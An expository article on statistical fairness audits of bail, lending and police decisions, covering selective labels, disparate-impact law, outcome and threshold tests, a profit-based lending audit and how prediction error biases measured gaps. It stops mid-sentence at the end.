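# Fairness audits that use machine-learned predictions of outcomes: sources of error and how to correct them

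## What these audits measure and why outcomes are missing

A fairness audit is a statistical check on whether a decision process treats people from different groups alike when they are alike in the respect that matters for the decision. A common example is bail in the United States, where a judge decides whether an arrested defendant goes home or waits for trial in jail. The usual grounds for detention are the chance that the defendant will miss court or commit a new offence. Suppose that a court's files show judges releasing 80% of defendants from one racial group, A, and 60% from another, B. An auditor can't conclude much from this 20-point gap alone, because the groups may differ in how many of their members would have missed court or committed a new offence after release. The auditor wants to know how much of the gap remains between defendants who would have behaved alike, but the files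 don't record what defendants held in jail would have done if released.

Discrimination researchers also use "audit" in an older sense, to mean a field experiment. *Testing discrimination in practice*, a textbook chapter, describes a 2004 experiment in which Bertrand and Mullainathan answered job advertisements with invented résumés that were identical except for the name. Résumés with white-sounding names received 50% more callbacks. Such an experiment needs no outcomes, because the researcher has made the applicants equal by design. An audit for disparate impact starts from the files of real people whom nobody has matched, so the auditor has to work out which of them were comparable.

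An audit can examine decisions made by people or by software. In some courts, for example, judges receive an algorithm's recommendation, which they can follow or ignore. An auditor can test whether comparable defendants receive similar recommendations, or whether they receive similar decisions from the judges. Kim and Eisler (2026), in *Disparate (Algorithmic) Advantage*, argue that software is much easier to audit. An auditor can run it on any file, change an input and run it again, while a judge decides each case once, for reasons that may not be recorded. They cite two employment cases. In *Wal-Mart v. Dukes*, the Supreme Court held that the plaintiffs had not shown that thousands of managers exercised their discretion in a common way. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal court described an AI screening system as a "unified policy" and gave preliminary approval to a nationwide collective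 action. The argument is sound for measuring gaps in recommendations, but not for measuring outcomes, because re-running a bail algorithm cannot show what detained defendants would have done if released.

### The quantities and their symbols

For each defendant, the audit requires the defendant's group, the contents of their file, the algorithm's recommendation, the judge's decision, and the true outcome, which is how the defendant would behave if released. Jailed defendants also have a true outcome, but it is counterfactual because they were not released.

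| Quantity | Symbol | In the bail audit | Known for |
|---|---|---|---|
| True outcome | $Y^*$ | 1 = misconduct if released, 0 = none | released defendants |
| Decision | $D$ | 1 = the judge releases, 0 = the judge detains | everyone |
| Recommendation | $T$ | 1 = the algorithm recommends release, 0 = detention | everyone it can score |
| Recorded characteristics | $X$ | age, charge, past arrests, past missed hearings | everyone |
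| Group | $G$ | A or B | everyone whose file states it |

For $D$ and $T$ the value 1 is always the favourable one. For $Y^*$ it is a matter of convention, and in bail 1 is the bad result. The raw gap in the court's decisions is

$$\Pr(D=1 \mid G=A) - \Pr(D=1 \mid G=B) = 0.80 - 0.60 = 0.20,$$

and an audit of the algorithm puts $T$ in place of $D$. The target of the audit is the true disparity, $\Delta$, which is the gap among people with the same $Y^*$, averaged over outcomes. "Risk" means the probability that $Y^*=1$ given some stated information. A judge who has watched the defendant in the courtroom and an auditor who has only $X$ can therefore assign different risks to the same person, and both can be right.

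### Why the true outcome is missing

Often the decision itself prevents anyone from observing the outcome. A court can learn whether a defendant would turn up for the hearing only if it releases the defendant. Similarly, a bank learns about repayment only from applicants to whom it lent money, and a hospital learns whether a patient has a blocked artery only if a doctor orders the test. This problem is called selective labels ("label" is the machine-learning word for a recorded outcome), because the records hold outcomes only for people whom an earlier decision-maker selected. If $Y$ is the recorded outcome, then $Y = Y^*$ where $D=1$, and $Y$ is blank where $D=0$. The blanks are not a random sample of cases, because judges try to detain the defendants who worry them. A later test could still reveal whether an untested patient has a blockage, but a detained defendant's conduct at liberty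 can't be recovered because it never took place.

Selective labels cause the most difficulty when the audit is of the judges. A judge released every defendant who has a recorded outcome, so the release rate among these defendants is 100% in both groups and cannot reveal a disparity. Auditing the algorithm is a little easier because it would have detained some of the defendants whom judges released. An auditor can therefore compare its recommendations between groups at a known $Y^*$, but only among released defendants.

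In other settings, outcomes are missing because they are expensive to determine. An expert could settle whether a post breaks a platform's rules, whether a benefits claim was valid or whether a scan shows a tumour, but no auditor can pay for a million careful reviews. Auditors therefore usually have true outcomes for a few hundred cases and none for the very large number that remain. This problem is easier to handle than the one in bail, because the auditor decides which cases the experts see and can draw them at random.

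A file can also lack $Y^*$ even if it has an entry for every person, because the entry is a proxy. Police data record arrests, which depend on where officers patrol as well as on what people do. If one neighbourhood gets more patrols, the same conduct leads to more arrests there, and an auditor who treats arrests as crimes will overestimate its residents' risk. Bail files have this problem as well as selective labels. Clerks record missed hearings directly, but new offences mostly enter the file through arrests.

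### Filling the blanks with predictions

Auditors commonly respond by predicting the missing outcomes. They give a learning algorithm, such as logistic regression or something more elaborate, the characteristics $X$ and outcomes $Y$ of defendants whose outcomes were recorded. The algorithm adjusts the model's weights so that the predicted probabilities fit the recorded outcomes as closely as possible. The auditors hold back some released defendants from this step and check the predictions against their actual outcomes. They then apply the model to the detained defendants. A predicted probability of 0.3 means an estimated 30 cases of misconduct per 100 defendants with this sort of record. Some auditors keep the probabilities, so that such a defendant counts as 0.3 of a person with $Y^*=1$ and 0.7 of a person with $Y^*=0$. Others use a cut-off to convert each probability to a yes or a no. In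 both cases, they compute the gap as if the predictions were the true outcomes, and the result is called the plug-in estimate.

A lot hangs on those predictions, as some invented figures for the court show.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Released, no misconduct | 720 | 360 |
| Released, misconduct | 80 | 240 |
| Detained, outcome unknown | 200 | 400 |
| All defendants | 1,000 | 1,000 |

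Among released defendants, the misconduct rate is 10% in group A and 40% in group B. A crude model that uses only the group would apply the same rates to detained defendants, predicting 20 cases of misconduct in A and 160 in B. But judges may have detained the people most likely to commit misconduct, in which case the real numbers could be 120 and 360, and the records are equally consistent with both possibilities.

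| If the detained… | Release rate where $Y^*=0$ | Release rate where $Y^*=1$ |
|---|---|---|
| behave like the released in their group | A 80%, B 60% | A 80%, B 60% |
| are the riskier defendants | A 90%, B 90% | A 40%, B 40% |

When we compare defendants who would have behaved alike, the full 20-point gap remains on the first line and disappears on the second. A model that uses more than group membership would do better, but it is also trained only on released defendants, and its predictions for detained defendants can be wrong if judges acted on information not in $X$.

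### Disparate impact in American law

The interest in comparable people has a legal counterpart. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the Supreme Court considered an employer that required high-school diplomas and standardised tests. It held that Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the federal law on employment discrimination, forbids neutral-looking requirements that disproportionately exclude racial minorities without sufficient justification, even if nobody meant to discriminate. Banks, Charles and colleagues recount in *Antidiscrimination Law in an AI-Pervaded World* that Congress wrote this doctrine into Title VII in 1991, and that the Court confirmed in *Inclusive Communities* (2015) that the Fair Housing Act allows such claims too. Raghavan and Kim describe the steps of an employment case in *Limitations of the “Four-Fifths Rule” and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness*.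 The plaintiff shows, usually with statistics, that a practice screens out a protected group. The employer can answer that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. The plaintiff may still win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative that would meet the employer's needs. The law therefore forbids adverse effects only when they are unjustified, so a gap between groups is not enough by itself.

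Federal agencies have largely abandoned disparate-impact doctrine since April 2025, when President Trump ordered them to eliminate it as far as possible. In April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) removed the "effects test" from its regulation under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which covers lending, with effect from 21 July (CFPB, *12 CFR Part 1002*). On 12 June the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the Act itself does not create disparate-impact liability, in *Whether the Equal Credit Opportunity Act Creates Disparate-Impact Liability* (2026). It applied the test from *Inclusive Communities*, under which liability depends on whether a statute's text refers to the consequences of actions or only to the actor's mindset. The Fair Housing Act refers to consequences ("otherwise make unavailable"). The credit statute forbids discriminating against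 an applicant "on the basis of" a protected trait, and the Office found nothing in it about effects. The Office acknowledged that the Supreme Court has never decided the question and that some lower courts have recognised such claims. It also accepted that a disparate impact may sometimes suggest intentional discrimination, so an audit still has some use as evidence of intent.

Three days before, the same office had found the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's (EEOC) Title VII guidelines unconstitutional, the Justice Department announced. By late October the EEOC had sent the White House a proposal to withdraw decades-old hiring guidelines for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) declared in its *Federal Trade Commission Policy Statement Regarding Disparate-Impact Claims and “Unfair Discrimination” Claims*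 that it would stop pursuing such claims "in any context". Berry (2026) reported the decision on 7 August in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*.

None of this repeals a statute. *The Death of Disparate Impact?* (2026), a law-firm commentary in the National Law Review, stresses that the Title VII opinion is only an opinion, and Kim and Eisler note that a later administration can overrule it. In September, fourteen state attorneys general issued guidance affirming that they will keep enforcing federal and state civil rights protections (Smith, 2026, *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*). On 29 October, the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued to overturn the CFPB's rule, according to an announcement from the plaintiffs' lawyers (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued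 Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). It was the second such suit, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*. So in late 2026 an American audit for disparate impact is more likely to serve a state agency, a private plaintiff or a firm checking its own practice than a federal enforcer.

### The four-fifths rule

Many practitioners compare selection rates instead of predicting outcomes. The best-known version of this comparison comes from guidelines on employee selection that four federal agencies issued in 1978. The agencies generally regard a selection rate below four-fifths of another group's as evidence of adverse impact. Raghavan and Kim give the example of an employer that selects 67% of Black applicants and 90% of white applicants. The ratio is 67/90, or 74%, which is below four-fifths. The ratio for the court above, 60/80 or 75%, is also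 below it. The calculation uses only $D$ (or $T$) and $G$, which the files already contain, so it needs no model and has no prediction error.

Raghavan and Kim stress that the four-fifths rule was never more than a rule of thumb, and that a ratio under 80% is neither necessary nor sufficient for a finding of disparate impact. One weakness is that the rule ignores sample size. A firm that hires 30 of 100 men and 20 of 100 women has the same ratio, 67%, as a firm that hires 3 of 10 men and 2 of 10 women, but hiring one more woman and one fewer man would reverse the result at the smaller firm. Courts therefore tend to prefer tests of statistical significance.

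A significance test addresses whether a gap could be due to chance, but it doesn't use $Y^*$, so it cannot show whether the gap is justified. The court's ratio is 75% whether the judges treated comparable defendants identically or released those from group B at a rate 20 points lower. Telling these cases apart requires evidence on how people would have turned out, which is as hard to get for an organization being sued as it is for an auditor. For example, an employer who wants to justify a hiring test by comparing scores with job performance has performance records only for the people it hired.

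## Choosing whom to compare

An auditor has to decide what makes two people alike before comparing how they were treated. In bail decisions, the auditor can compare release rates between groups among defendants who would do the same thing if released, or among defendants who seemed equally risky when the judge decided. Another method compares the outcomes of released defendants between groups. These comparisons can lead to different conclusions about the same decisions even if the auditor knows everyone's true outcome, so better data won't settle which one to use.

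### Same outcome, same risk and the outcome test

The true disparity, $\Delta$, compares people with the same true outcome. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2020), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms*, define it for a bail algorithm as an average of two gaps in release recommendations: the gap among defendants who would commit no misconduct, and the gap among defendants who would. The overall frequencies of the two outcomes serve as weights:

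$$\begin{aligned}\Delta = {}& (1-\bar\mu)\,\big[\Pr(T=1 \mid Y^*=0, G=A) - \Pr(T=1 \mid Y^*=0, G=B)\big] \\ & + \bar\mu\,\big[\Pr(T=1 \mid Y^*=1, G=A) - \Pr(T=1 \mid Y^*=1, G=B)\big]\end{aligned}$$

Here $\bar\mu$ is the share of defendants with $Y^*=1$ across both groups. A positive $\Delta$ means the algorithm favours group A. Replacing $T$ with $D$ gives the true disparity in the judges' decisions.

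Computer scientists say that an algorithm satisfies "equalized odds" if both gaps are zero. $\Delta = 0$ is a weaker condition, because gaps in opposite directions can cancel out. For example, if 32% of defendants would commit misconduct, an 8-point gap in favour of group A at $Y^*=0$ and a 17-point gap in favour of group B at $Y^*=1$ give a $\Delta$ of zero. Both gaps are therefore worth reporting alongside the average.

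The same-risk comparison replaces $Y^*$ with $R$, the probability that $Y^*=1$ given the information available at the time of the decision. Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring disparate impact in human and machine decisions*, take the gap in decision rates between people at the same level of $R$ and average it over everyone's $R$:

$$\Delta_R = E\big[\Pr(D=1 \mid G=A, R) - \Pr(D=1 \mid G=B, R)\big]$$

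Judges have to decide based on risk because nobody knows the outcome at the time of the hearing. The auditor has to estimate that risk from the files. Jung and colleagues propose a method for this called risk-adjusted regression.

The outcome test compares the success rates of the people whom the decision-maker selected in each group. Despite its name, it does not compare people with the same outcome. Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016), in *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*, trace the test to the economist Gary Becker, who argued that a bank without prejudice should see the same repayment rate from its white and minority borrowers. This should hold even if minority applicants are less creditworthy on average, he argued, because the bank would reject the weak applicants in both groups. If minority borrowers repay more often, the bank seems to be lending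 only to exceptionally good minority applicants. Researchers like the test because it requires outcomes only for the people selected, which are the outcomes that the records contain.

### Reducing the true disparity to four unknown numbers

The definition of $\Delta$ appears to require $Y^*$ for every defendant. Arnold and colleagues show that a few group averages are enough. For each group $g$, let

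$$\mu_g = E[Y^* \mid G=g] \qquad\text{and}\qquad \rho_g = E[T\,Y^* \mid G=g].$$

The mean outcome $\mu_g$ is the share of the group who would commit misconduct. Since $T$ and $Y^*$ are each 0 or 1, their product is 1 only when both are 1. The joint moment $\rho_g$ is therefore the share of the group who would commit misconduct and whom the algorithm would nevertheless release. Dividing it by $\mu_g$ gives the favourable rate among people with $Y^*=1$:

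$$\Pr(T=1 \mid Y^*=1, G=g) = \frac{\rho_g}{\mu_g}$$

The rest of the algorithm's release recommendations, a share $E[T \mid G=g] - \rho_g$ of the group, go to people with $Y^*=0$, who make up $1-\mu_g$ of it. So

$$\Pr(T=1 \mid Y^*=0, G=g) = \frac{E[T \mid G=g] - \rho_g}{1-\mu_g}.$$

The auditor can get $E[T \mid G=g]$ and the size of each group from the files, and $\bar\mu$ is the average of the two $\mu_g$ weighted by group size. The remaining unknowns are $\mu_A$, $\mu_B$, $\rho_A$ and $\rho_B$. All four are averages, so the auditor doesn't need to know how any particular detained defendant would have behaved. Arnold and colleagues estimated them for New York City using the near-random assignment of cases to judges.

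In an audit of the judges, $D$ takes the place of $T$, and the only remaining unknowns are $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$. The joint moment is now the share of defendants whom judges released and who then committed misconduct, which is in the files. In the court from the previous section, it is 0.08 for group A and 0.24 for group B. If the detained defendants behave like the released ones, $\mu_A = 0.10$ and $\mu_B = 0.40$, and the formulas give a $\Delta$ of 20 points. If the detained defendants are riskier, so that $\mu_A = 0.20$ and $\mu_B = 0.60$, $\Delta$ is zero.

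### A court where the comparisons disagree

Suppose a court with no hidden information has 1,000 defendants in group W and 1,000 in group B. Each defendant's risk of misconduct is either 0.2 or 0.6. The judge knows these risks exactly, releases everyone at 0.2 and detains everyone at 0.6, whatever their group. Low-risk defendants make up 80% of group W and 60% of group B.

| | Group W | Group B |
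|---|---|---|
| Risk 0.2, no misconduct | 640 | 480 |
| Risk 0.2, misconduct | 160 | 120 |
| Risk 0.6, no misconduct | 80 | 160 |
| Risk 0.6, misconduct | 120 | 240 |
| **Release rate, everyone** | 80% | 60% |
| **Release rate at risk 0.2** | 100% | 100% |
| **Release rate at risk 0.6** | 0% | 0% |
| **Release rate where $Y^*=0$** | 640/720 = 88.9% | 480/640 = 75.0% |
| **Release rate where $Y^*=1$** | 160/280 = 57.1% | 120/360 = 33.3% |
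| **Misconduct among the released** | 20% | 20% |

The raw gap is 20 points. At equal risk there is no gap at all, and the outcome test also finds nothing, because released defendants from both groups commit misconduct at the same rate. But the gap among defendants with the same true outcome is 13.9 points at $Y^*=0$ and 23.8 points at $Y^*=1$. Misconduct has an overall frequency of 0.32, so

$$\Delta = 0.68 \times 13.9 + 0.32 \times 23.8 \approx 17 \text{ points}.$$

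The same-outcome and same-risk comparisons give different results because risk is only a probability. Four in ten of the defendants at risk 0.6 would have caused no trouble, but the judge can't tell which ones. Group B has twice as many people in the high-risk category as group W, so more of its harmless members are placed there (160 out of 640, compared with 80 out of 720 in group W). If the judge could foresee everyone's conduct, every risk would be 0 or 1, and the two comparisons would be identical.

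### The dispute over outcomes and risk

Economists who condition on outcomes would count those 17 points as discrimination. Arnold and colleagues link their measure to Aigner and Cain's 1977 definition, under which an employer discriminates if it treats white and Black workers of the same objective productivity differently. In the example, the judge applies the same rule to both groups, but among defendants who would have turned up for court and stayed out of trouble, those in group B have a 25% chance of going to jail and those in group W have an 11% chance.

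$\Delta$ is deliberately broad. According to Arnold and colleagues, it captures prejudice, mistaken beliefs about a group, and accurate statistical discrimination, in which a decision-maker uses group membership as a correct but imperfect guide to individuals. It can also be non-zero when a decision-maker ignores race but relies on characteristics correlated with it.

Another advantage of conditioning on outcomes is that $Y^*$ doesn't depend on what anyone knew. Risk depends on the information used to estimate it, and a decision-maker can exploit this. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) gives the example of a bank that scores applicants by neighbourhood and ignores their income and credit history. If white and minority applicants from the same neighbourhood default at similar rates, the scores are calibrated, meaning that people with the same score default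 at similar rates whatever their group. The bank can then treat applicants with equal scores equally and still refuse creditworthy minority applicants who live in poor areas. An auditor who compared applicants with the same bank score would miss this practice, called redlining. To catch it with a same-risk comparison, the auditor must estimate risk using the income and credit history that the bank ignored.

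Leaving out group membership can distort a score as well. Corbett-Davies and Goel examined COMPAS, a commercial score for the risk of reoffending, in Broward County, Florida. Women with a score of seven reoffended less than 50% of the time, while men with the same score reoffended more than 60% of the time. A judge who treated a man and a woman with equal scores alike would therefore have been too harsh on the woman.

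Corbett-Davies and Goel nevertheless defend risk as the right basis for comparison. They argue that groups with different distributions of risk will normally have different error rates even if an algorithm measures each person's risk perfectly, so such a gap is poor evidence of unfairness. They justify a single cutoff by weighing costs and benefits. If detaining someone costs $c$ and preventing a crime is worth $b$, detention is worthwhile when $R \times b \ge c$, or $R \ge c/b$. A community that values preventing a crime at twice the cost of a detention should detain people whose risk is at least 50%. This cutoff doesn't depend on group membership, and the judge in the example applies it exactly.

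In this example, the judge could bring the disparity $\Delta$ to zero by releasing about 178 of the 400 high-risk defendants in group B while jailing all 200 defendants in group W with the same risk, or by jailing about 173 low-risk defendants from group W. Corbett-Davies and Goel warn that such adjustments can hurt every group, including the one they are meant to help. Most victims of violent crime know the offender, so the harm from releasing high-risk defendants falls largely on those defendants' own communities.

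They accept that a single cutoff isn't always right. For example, jailing a Black defendant might do more social damage than jailing a white one, which could justify different cutoffs. A lender might also reasonably vary its standards to improve the long-run distribution of wealth. But they would argue for such policies directly, by weighing costs and benefits, rather than by requiring equal error rates.

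The same disagreement arose publicly over COMPAS. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica reported that Black defendants in Broward County had a higher false positive rate than white defendants, which is a gap between people with the same true outcome. The developers replied that people with the same classification reoffended at similar rates in both groups, which is closer to the outcome test. Both findings can be true. Corbett-Davies and Goel cite a proof by Chouldechova that, when groups reoffend at different rates, no imperfect classifier can have both equal error rates and equal predictive values across groups. In the court with groups W and B, for example, misconduct rates are 20% among the released and 60% among the detained in both groups, but the error rates differ widely.

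Both sides' arithmetic is correct, and the choice depends on what the auditor wants to know. $\Delta$ measures how unequally a system burdens people who have, or would have, the same outcome, but it isn't by itself evidence of a double standard. In New York, Arnold and colleagues estimated that a machine-learning algorithm would release white defendants at a rate 8 percentage points higher than Black defendants with the same potential for misconduct, which was 77% of the raw gap in its recommendations. But an algorithm that recommends release whenever predicted risk is below a single cutoff applies the same standard to both groups. Its $\Delta$ must come from prediction errors, different distributions of risk, or both, and the 8-point gap alone isn't enough to tell how much each contributes. An auditor who wants to know whether a decision-maker held one group to a stricter standard should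 compare people at the same risk.

The law offers limited guidance on which disparities are justified. Corbett-Davies and Goel think that a cutoff on accurate risk estimates justifies a disparity, whereas Arnold and colleagues say that a non-zero $\Delta$ may indicate unlawful discrimination in many settings. Auditors who agree to compare people at equal risk can still disagree about how to average across risk levels. Jung and colleagues found that, in New York police stops, officers frisked low-risk Hispanic pedestrians more often than low-risk Black pedestrians, but the order was reversed at high risk. Which group fares worse overall therefore depends on the weight given to each risk level. Jung and colleagues know of no case law that resolves this.

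### Infra-marginality and the outcome test

Differences in risk distributions between groups can also distort the outcome test. Becker's reasoning applies to marginal applicants, those who only just qualify for a loan. If marginal minority applicants are more likely to repay than marginal white applicants, the bank is applying a stricter standard to minority applicants. But the records show average repayment among all borrowers, including those far above the cutoff, and a group's average depends on its risk distribution as well as on the cutoff. Economists call this problem infra-marginality.

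An outcome test can suggest discrimination even when a decision-maker holds everyone to the same standard. *Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact* (Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a bank whose white applicants have either a 95% or a 50% chance of repaying, and whose Black applicants have either a 99% or a 50% chance. The bank lends to everyone with at least a 90% chance, so white borrowers repay 95% of the time and Black borrowers 99% of the time. An auditor using the outcome test would wrongly conclude that the bank demanded more of Black applicants. *Choosing an algorithmic fairness metric for an online marketplace* (2022), a paper about LinkedIn, makes the same point about hiring. An employer that sets the same standard for two groups can still get better-performing hires from one of them if the groups' qualifications are distributed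 differently.

The error can also make it look as if minorities are held to a lower standard, which would harm them when the decision is whether to search someone. Simoiu and colleagues imagine white drivers with a 1% or a 75% chance of carrying contraband and Black drivers with a 1% or a 50% chance. Police who search everyone above 10% will find contraband on 75% of the white drivers they search and 50% of the Black drivers. The officers apply the same threshold to both groups, but the lower success rate suggests that they search Black drivers on weaker evidence.

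Comparing search rates as well doesn't always help. In another of Simoiu and colleagues' examples, police search 71% of "red" drivers and 64% of "blue" drivers, and the searches succeed 39% and 44% of the time. Red drivers are searched more often and less successfully, which suggests discrimination against them. That conclusion is correct if police search red drivers when their risk exceeds 30% and blue drivers when it exceeds 35%. But cutoffs of 30% for red drivers and 25% for blue drivers, which discriminate against blue drivers, could produce the same four numbers. This can happen if blue drivers' risks are more spread out, so that officers can more easily tell the guilty from the innocent. Such a difference could easily arise in practice, because innocent members of a minority who expect the police to mistreat them may act nervously and so look more like guilty people.

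Researchers have tried to get around infra-marginality by modelling behaviour. As Simoiu and colleagues recount, Knowles and co-authors argued in 2001 that drivers respond to the chance of a search by carrying contraband more or less often, until the average success rate equals the rate at the cutoff. Critics objected that every driver would need to know their own chance of being searched. Simoiu and colleagues instead developed the threshold test, a statistical model that estimates cutoffs and risk distributions together. They applied it to 4.5 million traffic stops by North Carolina's 100 largest police departments and concluded that infra-marginality had probably made the ordinary outcome test's results misleading there. However, many combinations of cutoff and distribution fit the observed rates, so the threshold test's results depend partly on the assumed shape of the distributions.

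### The robust outcome test

Gaebler and Goel (2025), in *A simple, statistically robust test of discrimination*, found a condition under which agreement between selection rates and success rates is conclusive. In this test, $R$ is an applicant's chance of repaying a loan, so higher values are better, and the bank lends to members of group $g$ when $R$ is at least $t_g$. The bank discriminates against group 1 if $t_1 > t_0$. The theorem assumes that both groups have applicants throughout the range of $R$, and that the share of applicants who belong to group 1 moves in only one direction as $R$ increases. If the bank lends to some members of group 1, and

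$$\Pr(D=1 \mid G=1) < \Pr(D=1 \mid G=0)$$

$$\Pr(\text{repays} \mid D=1, G=1) > \Pr(\text{repays} \mid D=1, G=0),$$

then $t_1 > t_0$. In words, a group that gets fewer loans and repays them more often must face a higher standard.

The assumption about group shares is equivalent to the monotone likelihood ratio property. If $f_g(r)$ is the density of group $g$ at repayment chance $r$, the property holds when the ratio $f_1(r)/f_0(r)$ rises throughout or falls throughout as $r$ increases. One group, which we can call the stronger, then has at least as large a share of its members above any cutoff as the other group does, and its members above that cutoff repay at least as often on average.

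The proof in Gaebler and Goel's *Supporting Information for A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination* uses these consequences to rule out the alternative, that the bank does not hold group 1 to a higher standard ($t_1 \le t_0$).

- If group 1 is the stronger group, it would get loans at least as often under a common cutoff. A lower cutoff for group 1 can only increase its lending rate, so that rate can't be the smaller one.
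- If group 1 is the weaker group, its borrowers would repay no more often than group 0's under a common cutoff. A lower cutoff lets in worse prospects and can only reduce its repayment rate, so that rate can't be the larger one.

Either way, one of the two inequalities fails, so the auditor doesn't need to know which group is stronger. Gaebler and Goel extend the result to decision-makers who don't use sharp cutoffs, if they respond to risk similarly in both groups.

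The property holds for two normal distributions only if they have the same variance, and for two different beta distributions only if their curves cross exactly once. The red and blue drivers violate it because the blue drivers' risks are much more spread out. Gaebler and Goel's 2024 preprint, *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination*, contains a lending example in which the property fails for the same reason. A bank uses the same 50% cutoff for both groups, lends to 50% of the red group and 38% of the blue group, and gets repayment rates of 62% and 67%. The robust test would wrongly indicate discrimination against the blue group.

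To see how often such violations occur, Gaebler and Goel estimated risk distributions for loan applicants, defendants with COMPAS scores, pedestrians stopped by the police and law-school applicants. The property held approximately in all four cases. They then simulated decisions with many combinations of cutoffs. When the robust test indicated discrimination, it was nearly always right, while the ordinary outcome test often indicated discrimination against the group that the simulated decision-makers had favoured. But the robust test is often inconclusive, especially if one group is much stronger than the other, as in the law-school data.

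This is reassuring, but the risk estimates are affected by selective labels. Gaebler and Goel acknowledge that their estimates are approximate for this reason, and because they lacked some of the information the decision-makers had.

In their main application, Gaebler and Goel looked at decisions to search people whom officers had already stopped, using data on 2.8 million stops by 56 Californian law enforcement agencies in 2022. A search is unwelcome, so here discrimination means a lower cutoff, and the warning sign is a group that officers search more often but with less success. Relative to white people, they found this pattern for Black people in 33 agencies and for Hispanic people in 32. Nearly all the other results were inconclusive. With the ordinary outcome test, about a third of the agencies appeared to search white people on weaker evidence than Black people, which would contradict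 most research on American policing.

Gaebler and Goel could not check the likelihood ratio property in the Californian data, because officers recorded many details only when they carried out a search. They relied on the property holding approximately for the pedestrian stops. Simoiu and colleagues suggested that innocent Black drivers may be harder to tell from guilty ones because they expect mistreatment. If so, the property could fail in some agencies. The finding in 33 agencies is therefore good evidence of a widespread pattern but weaker evidence about any single agency. The test also doesn't measure the size of a difference in standards. Because it tests for a difference in cutoffs, it would not find discrimination in the court with groups W and B, where $\Delta$ is 17 points.

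### Comparing profits: an audit of an online lender

A decision-maker can apply different standards by accident. Gaebler and Goel give the example of a bank that uses one cutoff for everyone but overestimates one group's risk, so members of that group must actually be lower-risk than others to get a loan. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) looked for such errors at a large American fintech platform, where software approved and priced personal loans without human involvement.

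They compared profits instead of default rates. A lender can charge risky borrowers more interest, and in a competitive market a lender indifferent to risk should price every loan to have the same expected return. Average returns should then be equal across groups even if their risks differ, so infra-marginality doesn't bias the comparison. If loans to one group earn more, the lender has overcharged its members relative to their risk. An earlier version of the study, *A Profit-Based Measure of Lending Discrimination* by Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, stresses that the basic comparison requires only repayment data, not the lender's risk model.

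The main sample was 79,251 three-year loans from 2019, with each borrower's monthly repayments. Lenders may not ask applicants for such loans about their race or gender, so the platform estimated the probability of each race from surnames and location, and gender from first names. Coots and colleagues pooled the payments for each group, using these probabilities as weights, and calculated the annualised internal rate of return, the yearly interest rate at which the repayments are worth exactly the sum lent.

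| Borrowers | Annual return to the lender |
|---|---|
| Black | 7.7% |
| White, Hispanic and Asian | between 8.3% and 8.8% |
| Men | 8.3% |
| Women | 9.1% |

The platform earned less from Black borrowers than from borrowers of other races, and less from men than from women. Black borrowers and men received better terms relative to their risk.

Coots and colleagues considered two other explanations for the lower profits on loans to Black borrowers and men. The lender was averse to risk and aimed for higher returns on riskier loans, so these groups could have been less profitable because they were unusually safe. But they were among the riskiest groups, and the lender's own profit targets for them were among the highest. Black borrowers and men might also have shopped around more and accepted only good offers. To check this, the researchers used 125,345 applications from 2021 to 2023 to predict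 returns if every approved applicant had taken the loan they first requested, and found the same pattern of gaps.

The most likely cause was miscalibration. The platform withheld its risk score, so Coots and colleagues trained their own model on the same inputs, without race or gender. Their model underestimated how often Black borrowers defaulted and overestimated how often women did. The platform's prices were consistent with this pattern, since at a given interest rate Black borrowers defaulted more often than white borrowers, and women less often than men.

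Adding race and gender to the model removed the miscalibration but hardly changed its overall accuracy. The probability that it ranked a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen repayer went from 0.665 to 0.667. A model can therefore misjudge particular groups and still score about as well on a standard measure of accuracy. Using the better-calibrated model would have lowered the approval rate by 3 percentage points for Black applicants and raised it by 1.5 points for women. Black borrowers' average interest rate would have risen by 0.8 points. Fair-lending law forbids lenders to use race or gender in this way, so the platform could not adopt this model.

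Errors in the estimated demographics may make the gaps look smaller than they are. The results also come from one lender, although Coots and colleagues cite other studies that found similar miscalibration in credit scores. More fundamentally, the audit can measure returns only on loans the platform made. If the platform had rejected a random half of its qualified minority applicants and priced the remaining loans correctly, profits would have been equal across groups and the audit would have found no gap.

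## How prediction error distorts the measured gap

Any model mispredicts some people's outcomes, even if it learned from a representative sample. An auditor who compares defendants with the same predicted outcome will therefore mix people who would have behaved differently, which can create a false gap, hide a real one or reverse its sign. Models trained only on released defendants make further errors because those defendants are not a representative sample.

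### Equal error rates do not protect the audit

A model's mistakes can distort the measured gap even when they are equally common in both groups, as an invented example shows. In this court, 30% of group W and 45% of group B would commit misconduct if released. Judges release 85% of the defendants who would behave well and 45% of those who would not, whatever their group, so the true disparity is zero. The cases are too recent to have outcomes, so the auditor uses a model to predict, yes or no, whether each defendant would commit misconduct. In both groups, the model flags 70% of the defendants who would commit misconduct and clears 80% of the rest. Among defendants with the same true outcome, its mistakes are unrelated to the judges' decisions.

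| Per 1,000 defendants | Group W | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted safe, would behave well | 560 | 440 |
| Predicted safe, would commit misconduct | 90 | 135 |
| **Release rate, predicted safe** | 79.5% | 75.6% |
| Predicted misconduct, would behave well | 140 | 110 |
| Predicted misconduct, would commit it | 210 | 315 |
| **Release rate, predicted misconduct** | 61.0% | 55.4% |

The auditor finds a gap of 3.9 points among defendants predicted safe and 5.6 points among the others. If the groups are the same size, the plug-in estimate of $\Delta$ is 4.5 points, and all of it comes from prediction error. The model misses the same fraction of cases in each group, but group B has more cases to miss. As a result, 23.5% of group B's "safe" defendants would commit misconduct, compared with 13.8% of group W's, and judges release such people less often. The gap among those predicted safe is

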